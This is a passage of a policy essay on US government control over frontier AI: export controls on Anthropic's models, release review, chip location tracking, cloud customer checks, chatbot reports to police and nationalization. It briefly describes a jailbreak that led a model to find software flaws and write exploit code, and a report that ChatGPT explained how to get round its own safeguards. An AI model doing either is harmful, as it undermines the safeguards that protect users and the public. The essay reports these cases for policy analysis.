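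Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why it was unclear whether these powers were enough. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The regulation on military intelligence also covers only particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign spies a factual basis.

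Lutnick named that fear in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that in conversations with the company, officials had described a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but had given only verbal evidence of it.

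Amazon researchers produced the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's unwillingness to address the problem and a resulting loss of trust.

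In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that led to the letter.

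Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Commerce's rules let a company ask the under secretary to reconsider a decision, but the under secretary reports to Lutnick. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A court could mainly consider whether Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the court may have had nothing left to decide once the controls ended.

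Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

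By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only security, but a company could not tell from that word what the government would require of the next model.

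### GPT-5.6 from notice to release

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through the process without a legal order. The company had told officials about the model before the Anthropic letter, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to release it to a small group first. OpenAI did so on 26 June and gave the government the participants' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

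The table follows GPT-5.6 through these steps. The last row shows what happened to Anthropic, and what OpenAI risked by refusing.

| Step | Who decided | Legal basis | Public reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shows the model to officials | OpenAI | None needed | Cooperation with the government | None needed |
| Officials ask for a limited launch | The administration | None cited | General security concerns | None, but OpenAI could refuse |
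| The first users get access | OpenAI, with government vetting | None cited | No published criteria | None for a company left out |
| Broad release | Disputed: officials reportedly cleared it, but the White House says companies decide | None cited | No published findings | None |
| A company's model is restricted by letter | The commerce secretary | The 2018 export act and regulations | A stated risk, with little explanation | The under secretary, or a narrow court challenge |

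A licensing agency would normally have to publish its criteria, explain a refusal and defend it in court. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission that no law required, so there was no formal refusal to challenge. Companies would be no better off under the executive order, because the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) describes it as a way for companies and agencies to report flaws, check them and distribute repairs quickly under existing law. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security run it with private companies. For example, if several companies scan the same open-source program with AI, Gold Eagle can keep them from duplicating work and send the repair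 to the most exposed users first.

That same week, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, links this to Gold Eagle and says the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The official announcement of Gold Eagle does not mention choosing a model's users. The part of the order on trusted partners is a likelier source of the practice.

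A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, saying that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). The denial accurately describes the order, and OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 when it liked. But it is hard to accept as a description of what happened in June, because OpenAI had publicly attributed its limited launch to a government request and Mythos 5 had returned only after Commerce exempted its users. The evidence that officials now choose partners for every new model is much weaker and comes mainly from CNBC's two unnamed sources.

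### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Some details reached the press after a meeting with large technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, describe an exemption for cheaper open models.

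Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of these conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The exemption may spare many of them a review, but developers that cannot read it cannot know exactly whom it covers. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, in The Information, reported that companies were also competing to become trusted partners without knowing how the administration picked them.

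The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December Congress had not passed any of the bills that would put release review into law, so the review still depended on the executive order, the framework and Commerce's power to send another letter.

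### How a request can work like a licence

Governments often regulate by asking for something and hinting at the consequences of refusing. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu defended such threats for new and fast-changing industries, where a formal rule may arrive too late or lock in the wrong standard for years. A threat is quick to make and easy to withdraw. But courts seldom get to review threats, because companies usually comply.

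At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler came close to describing the method when he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

A company may have reason to comply with a government request even if it thinks refusing would probably not lead to a shutdown. OpenAI's limited launch delayed its broad release by 12 days, while Anthropic lost Fable 5 for about 18 days. If a day of shutdown costs a company three times as much as a day of delay, because people already rely on the model, an 18-day shutdown costs as much as 54 days of delay. Complying then costs less on average than refusing if the chance of a shutdown after a refusal is above 12/54, or about 22%. The threefold ratio is invented, but two weeks after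 the Anthropic letter, OpenAI could easily have put the chance above 22%.

The Supreme Court has sometimes treated a government request as coercion. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing books it considered unsuitable for young people, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and had police officers visit to ask what they had done. In 1963 the court ruled in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though distributors were legally free to ignore the notices. The publishers had brought the case because their distributor had stopped selling the books instead of contesting the notices.

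That precedent would help a developer if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers. It would help less if they asked the developer to delay releasing a model that can break into computers, because courts have not settled whether releasing a model is protected speech, and preventing cyberattacks is a much stronger reason for the government to intervene than disapproval of a novel.

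### The case for reviewing models first

A model that can find flaws faster than companies can repair them helps attackers as soon as it is public, and withdrawing the model later cannot undo an attack. A few weeks of restricted access would let banks, hospitals and software companies find and repair some of those flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted a version of this policy before the government became involved. TechTarget reported that the head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, praised the order's phased approach.

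Government review has some advantages over leaving review to each company. The NSA knows which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and can use secret information in its tests. Officials can also hold competing companies to the same precautions, and they can act quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, while Congress had not passed a law eight months after Mythos Preview.

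Anthropic, the company most affected by the review, agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. In June it objected mainly to how officials had used their power, arguing that such a power should come from a statute and follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Secrecy, favouritism and pressure

Critics doubt that the administration had the expertise it relied on. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks for too long and had not hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Fable 5 episode partly supports him. Officials approved the model, according to Anthropic's side, and then restricted it three days later over a jailbreak that may have added nothing to what weaker models could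 do.

Others object to the delay itself. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) thinks the restrictions could help Chinese competitors. A review with no fixed end could affect that competition more than a 12-day delay, which would matter little.

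The objection most relevant to power grabs is that officials can ask for things unrelated to security. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that limits on speech could become a condition of approval, as in China's filing system. Outsiders might not learn of such a demand, because the company would have reason to keep quiet and officials could describe any delay in approval as a security matter.

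Favouritism could also suit the largest companies. Just Security notes that agencies were to write the rules with AI developers, and that the order named no other private group. A big developer with good contacts in Washington may prefer a secret process it can influence to a public rule that binds everyone equally. It would then have less reason to resist when officials later wanted something else.

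### Abuse or unchecked discretion

The record contains a great deal of evidence that officials have unchecked discretion in the review, meaning that they could use it to punish a critic, reward a friend or influence what models tell people, without much risk of anyone finding out or stopping them. It contains little evidence that they have done so.

The strongest reason to suspect abuse is that Commerce restricted Anthropic while the company was fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) mentions speculation that the government had singled the company out. If weaker models could produce the same exploit, it is fair to ask why only Anthropic's newest models needed a licence. Anthropic also received a legal order with criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI received a request.

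Other facts make retaliation less likely. Amazon's researchers first raised the concern, and Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Commerce also lifted the controls fairly quickly, when it could have kept them for months to hurt Anthropic. Anthropic may have received an order and OpenAI a request simply because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not.

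The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a sharp critique from a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It says the system would allow officials to give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or to hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Neither is known to have happened.

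That is only mildly reassuring, because abuse of this review would be hard to detect. The benchmark is classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government treats developers alike when their models get similar test results. The criteria for choosing trusted partners are also secret, which makes it hard to compare the companies the government accepted with those it turned away. The government could publish its criteria, the names of the partners and a short explanation whenever it delays a model, while keeping the test questions secret because they might help attackers.

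## Chip tracking, customer checks and chat reports: from safety tool to state control

Unlike release review, which affects a few companies for a few weeks at a time, other tools against misuse run continuously and reach many more people. Governments can require chips to have location verification, cloud companies to check who rents computing power, and developers to report dangerous users to the police. These measures could help stop smugglers and killers, but they could also help a government find its opponents or cut off their access to AI. International rules on terrorist finance show how such a change of purpose can happen.

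### How rules on terrorist finance reached charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it told countries to make sure terrorists could not use non-profit organisations to raise or move money. Some charities had served as cover. FATF cannot pass laws, but it assesses countries and publicly lists those with weak controls, which can make foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

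The rule, now called Recommendation 8, gave governments both a reason and an excuse to control charities. Statewatch's *FATF rules on civil society and "terrorist financing" rewritten* describes governments that cited it to justify more surveillance and restrictions on foreign funding for human rights work. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, nominally about financing weapons of mass destruction, that let the interior minister suspend charity staff and board members facing terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors have also brought such charges against journalists and lawyers. According to STGM, a Turkish centre that supports civil society groups, national rules based on Recommendation 8 did the most damage to the collection and distribution of aid.

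Nicaragua went further. *FATF’s Recommendation 8*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Nicaragua's government cracked down on non-profits under the guise of complying with FATF. By August 2024 the government had closed more than 5,000 organisations, 1,500 of them in one day, often on the grounds that they had not filed proper financial reports.

FATF did not need to intend repression for this to happen. It wrote a broad duty, national parliaments turned it into laws covering most charities, and ministries then chose whom to investigate. FATF's drafting may have contributed, since FATF acknowledged in a consultation paper that some countries may have read its examples of possible measures as compulsory.

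FATF first rewrote the rule in 2016, after non-profits had campaigned for almost three years. Statewatch hoped this would soon end the abuse, but Turkey passed its law four years later. In 2021 FATF began reviewing the unintended effects of its standards, and in October 2023 it amended Recommendation 8 again. In a statement quoted by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, it conceded that misapplication of its rules had a "chilling effect" on legitimate charities. Countries must now identify which organisations are at risk and take proportionate measures against that risk, instead of regulating the whole sector. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that new guidance included examples of bad practice for the first time.

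RUSI expected the new guidance to be another cosmetic change. It has good reason for doubt, because the correction took 22 years and FATF cannot reopen a charity that a government has closed. Still, the amendment removes an excuse for overly strict rules, and governments that care about their FATF rating may now have to defend such rules as well as those that are too weak.

### Chips that prove where they are

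US officials want to know whether advanced AI chips sold to one country end up in another, usually China. A trusted server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another device cannot easily impersonate it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the key and having another computer reply.

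The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report chips that had been moved or tampered with. Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed chips, also proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly recommends that location checks always be on and that new chips have to pass them to function. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

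A location check by itself identifies a chip and its rough location, but not who is using the chip or for what, and it cannot stop the chip from running. Remote control is much more powerful. In one design, a chip runs only while it holds a digital licence that expires after a set amount of use. Whoever holds the signing key can stop the chip by declining to renew the licence. The key holder would probably be the chip's manufacturer, acting on the Commerce Department's instructions.

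To use this against opponents at home, a president would need Congress or an emergency power to extend the requirement from exported chips to domestic ones. Officials could then withhold licences from a chosen data centre. This would be a clumsy way to silence a newspaper, because thousands of other customers might lose service too. It would work better as a threat against an AI developer that refused a government demand, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Barnett, who wants such controls for safety, writes that steering or slowing AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it.

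China has already raised concerns about such a switch in American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. It later argued that a kill switch would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

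Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation suited it. But if Congress requires location checks, customers will have to trust a mechanism they cannot fully inspect, and chipmakers will find it harder to make a denial like Nvidia's. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that could show where customers' chips were. Making installation optional protects honest owners but also lets smugglers refuse.

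### Checks on people who rent computing power

A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it remotely instead of importing one. For years US export rules allowed this because the Commerce Department did not treat remote use as an export. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 substantially narrows that position without entirely reversing it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

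Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule on chip sales. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Sellers therefore have to ask about a data centre's customers, and data centres have to ask who owns those customers.

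"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The limit therefore covers large training projects but not most ordinary customers. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer's work across several sites.

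A customer check can show a customer's name, its owners and how much computing power it rents, without requiring anyone to inspect what it computes. The cloud company can cut off a customer, and Commerce can cut off the cloud company's supply of chips. Data centres that already served covered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A cloud company that depends on new chips will probably drop a customer it has doubts about before Commerce asks it to.

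Under a separate January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, exporters must give the US government a description of the buyer's customer checks and a list of intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The November rule covers foreign companies, so Commerce could not simply add an American opposition party to it. But officials can change the foreign categories quickly. Commerce's export bureau announced that the Treasury and the president's National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public can comment until January 2027.

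Customer checks can also gradually gain new purposes. US banks must identify the people who own their business customers, to help expose money laundering. In November 2026 the Treasury's financial crime bureau proposed immigration-related changes to those checks, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal does not target political opponents, but a similar change to cloud checks could add a question about a customer's affiliations without a new database.

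An emergency can shorten the process to days. In February 2022 Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It ordered banks to freeze participants' accounts without a court order, and brought crowdfunding sites under the reporting rules for money laundering and terrorist financing. Police supplied names, and banks froze more than 200 accounts. The government ended the emergency after nine days, and a federal court ruled in 2024 that declaring it was unreasonable. Courts and political pressure did act as checks, but the banks had complied long before any judge ruled. A cloud company with verified customer records could comply with a similar order just as fast.

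### When developers report users to the police

Chat monitoring reveals far more about a person than a customer check does. Developers commonly use software to scan conversations for signs of serious harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that people reviewed conversations in which users appeared to be planning to hurt others, and that it might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

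In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June but had not told the police. After meeting ministers, the company said it would have reported the messages under its new protocols, according to The Logic. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and explained how to get round its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code, but the federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applied to AI companies.

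The Canadian federal government's main response was *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in the House of Commons in June and still before Parliament in the autumn. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a large chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. A new Digital Safety Commission would write guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to someone else.

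The bill says it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses violent intent unless software checks each message for such intent. That software need not show the message to anyone, but the user loses much more privacy when the company stores the result or passes it to a person. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties but does not exempt chatbots.

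In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) recalls that Canada considered stronger duties in 2021, when a proposal would have made online platforms monitor users and report quickly to the police. Critics warned that companies would report lawful speech to protect themselves, and the government left those duties out of its next bill. Geist sees little difference between typing something into a chatbot and typing it into a search engine or an email. He would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies.

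Excessive reporting is a risk partly because so few users are planning attacks. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning an attack, and its software flags 18 of them along with one in every 10,000 other users. The company then has 18 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. If it makes the software more sensitive, it might catch a nineteenth attacker but flag one in every 1,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading those people's conversations. Bill C-34 carries penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, and *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, published in The Epoch Times, predicts that they will make companies overcautious. The police guidelines only describe when a company "should" report, so public anger after an attack may put as much pressure on companies as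 fines do.

Police can also request records. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were investigating a website that hosted child abuse images, and the suspect had told an undercover agent about harmless prompts he had entered into ChatGPT. The agents asked OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them. OpenAI had reported receiving 71 government requests for user information in the second half of 2024, a small number for a service of its size.

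That warrant targeted a suspect, which limits how far such a tool can reach. A "reverse" warrant requires a company to identify everyone who used a particular search term. In 2020 Denver police served one on Google to find everyone who had searched for the address of a house where arsonists had killed five people. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, even though the warrant lacked grounds to suspect any particular person. A government could use a similar request to find out from an AI developer who had sought help organising a march.

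Chat reports would need the least change of these tools to become useful against a government's opponents. At present, developers decide whom to report, within the law's requirements, and the police decide what to do next. Bill C-34 would let the commission revise its reporting guidelines without a vote in Parliament. If the commission replaced the criterion of a risk of death or serious injury with a vaguer one, a threat to public order, the guidelines could cover protest organisers. A company's reviewers might still refuse to report lawful protest, but they couldn't if software sent the reports automatically.

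Another bill, C-22, would make it easier for authorities to follow up on reports and records. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a group that opposes the bill, says police could obtain information about a subscriber's identity if they had grounds to suspect an offence, rather than grounds to believe one, as they need now. The government could also require some companies to keep metadata (records of communications other than their content). According to Geist, officials have said these powers could reach AI services.

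### Building limits into the tools

The simplest protection is to collect less. A chip can prove that it is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore without revealing its exact location, and a cloud company can report only customers above a high threshold. Bill C-34's focus on death and serious injury follows the same principle. Collecting less limits what officials can do with the records they already hold, but it does not stop a later law from requiring more.

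Privacy-preserving verification lets someone check a fact without seeing the underlying data. An independent checker could confirm that a customer is not from a prohibited country and send the Commerce Department only a yes or no. For chats, Anthropic's Clio system uses AI to sort conversations into broad groups and remove identifying details, so staff can study patterns of misuse without reading individual chats. These methods are less helpful for stopping one person, because a report to the police has to identify them.

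Shared keys could prevent one official from shutting down chips. Suppose a manufacturer, a court, a regulator, an industry body and an allied government each hold a key. If chips stop only when three of the five sign a shutdown order, a president who controls the regulator still needs two more signatures. But if chips need three signatures each month to keep running, any three holders can stop them by not signing. Requiring all five signatures would make a shutdown order harder to abuse, but it would let any one holder stop chips that need monthly approval.

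Barnett's proposal is closer to the second system because a smuggler could defeat a shutdown order by disconnecting the chips from the internet, whereas chips that need regular permission would stop by themselves. Requiring permission works better against smugglers, but it is riskier if a government misuses it. The keyholders also need to be independent of the president, which the Clipper chip's two escrow agencies were not.

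Sunset clauses make a power expire unless legislators renew it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has one. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. A court opinion released in May 2023 showed that the FBI had searched that data for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress renewed the law the following April with new limits on searches. The deadline gave critics leverage, but the programme continued despite the evidence of misuse. A sunset clause for chip controls would have a further weakness, because the mechanism would remain in chips already sold and a later government could ask to use it.

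### The danger of having no tools

Defenders of these measures reply that refusing moderate controls now could lead to much harsher ones after a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument behind this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, for example, even a very small share of people who wanted mass destruction could destroy civilisation, so governments would have to be able to stop nearly all of them in advance. Bostrom described an extreme form of such prevention, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones.

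Governments do tend to take new powers after attacks. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened surveillance, 45 days after 11 September 2001, and FATF wrote its charity rule in the same period. Barnett adds a technical reason to act early, citing estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. That is below the November rule's limit, so a government that waited would have to monitor many more owners, including much smaller ones.

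The same calculation weakens the claim that modest tools would prevent harsher ones. If the number of chips needed keeps falling, the threshold has to fall too, and checks that begin with large data centres will spread to small ones. Barnett's own plan for restraining AI would also restrict some research and might include regular interviews with researchers. Tumbler Ridge also counts against the claim, because OpenAI was already monitoring chats before the shooting, and its failure to report led to demands for stronger duties.

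Bostrom acknowledged that building a system capable of total surveillance is risky even if nobody intends to use it for that. He suggested requiring several independent parties to approve its operation and giving each decision-maker only the information they need. His argument supports coarse location checks better than it supports chat reports. Location checks reveal almost nothing about individuals and would help a government find the hardware behind a dangerous project. Chat reports expose what people think and plan, but a careful attacker can avoid them by running a model on a private computer.

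## Plans for a single government AI project

Some people want the state to take over building AI models from private companies, in addition to controlling chips and users. This usually means merging the leading American developers into one project under government control. One project could guard dangerous models better than several competing firms, but it would also give a head of state exclusive access to the models, which is how Forethought's executive coup scenario begins.

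### The Manhattan Project and the 1946 act

In 1942, the US Army began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, many of them through contractors such as DuPont, and cost about $2 billion. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

The War Department then backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the programme in peacetime. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

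Only the commission could own plutonium, enriched uranium, or plants that could make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies needed a licence to trade significant amounts of uranium ore. The act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making bombs or their explosive material, and promised to compensate their owners.

A new category of secret, "restricted data", covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their material or using that material for power, unless the commission chose to release it. A physicist's new idea could therefore be secret as soon as he had it. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who wanted access. In 1954 the commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb and later opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen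 bomb. The US energy secretary voided that decision in 2022.

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A joint committee of 18 legislators had a right to full and current information about the commission's work. Courts could review the commission's decisions under the ordinary law on federal agencies. That law does not apply to the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

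These limits restrained the generals more than the president. The commission could make weapons only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and he could order it to hand them over to the armed forces. He also made the final decision when the military and the commission disagreed. The act set no rules on how anyone could use the weapons, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb.

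The US nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949, is weak evidence about how a government would use AI. No president used the bomb to avoid an election, but an atomic bomb is nearly useless against opponents at home. AI could pick out their donors for tax audits or do the work of officials who refuse orders. It is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and the abilities that help a company with its accounts can also help a government with surveillance.

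Nuclear material was also much easier to nationalize, because the state had made nearly all of it and hardly anyone else had a use for it. Frontier AI belongs to private companies with customers in almost every industry. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but they are harder to police. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, but nothing physical in a data centre distinguishes permitted computations from forbidden ones.

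### From a forecast to calls for confiscation

Most proposals for a central project concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood what superhuman AI would mean for military power. In his view, the government would not need to seize AI companies, because they could join through contracts like Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. He thought a start-up could not keep its models safe from Chinese spies, and he trusted the government's chain of command more than an AI company's chief executive.

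Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. It recommended giving AI, cloud and data centre companies long-term contracts and the highest government priority for supplies. Despite the name, the plan would have left the companies in private hands. Congress has not adopted it.

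Nationalization then began to appear in bills. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models. The department would also have to suggest ways, including "potential nationalization", to manage superhuman AI if it seemed likely to arise. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes the same phrase in a more recent draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning.

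By 2026 the idea had supporters with very different aims. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and officials in the Trump administration reportedly discussed taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty because a few rich people control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but that law lets a president require companies to accept contracts, not confiscate them, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but seizing them under a national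 defence law would put their models directly under the president, who commands the security state.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full state ownership and partial stakes. It expects that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches succeed, and that companies would compete for political favour. Its best evidence is U.S. Steel, where the administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar stake in an AI company could let officials influence its models' answers to users. The institute would address worries about AI with broad taxes and general regulations. Those could spread the wealth from AI, but they would be a weak defence against a company about to become more powerful than the state.

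### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization would give the government much of this control while the companies stayed private. According to the Cairo Review, it has already begun and has three stages. First, the government uses tests and compulsory reports to learn what the companies are doing. Then it sets conditions on access, for instance by deciding who may use a risky model. Finally, it brings the companies into its own operations, with classified versions of their models and priority access to chips and electricity. Full government ownership would become a serious option only if these measures failed or there was a crisis. The review of new models that began in June 2026 already has features of the second stage.

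Four kinds of event could speed this up: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

Most of the levers have precedents in other American industries.

| Lever | Precedent | What a head of state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who work inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear power stations | Early knowledge of what new models can do |
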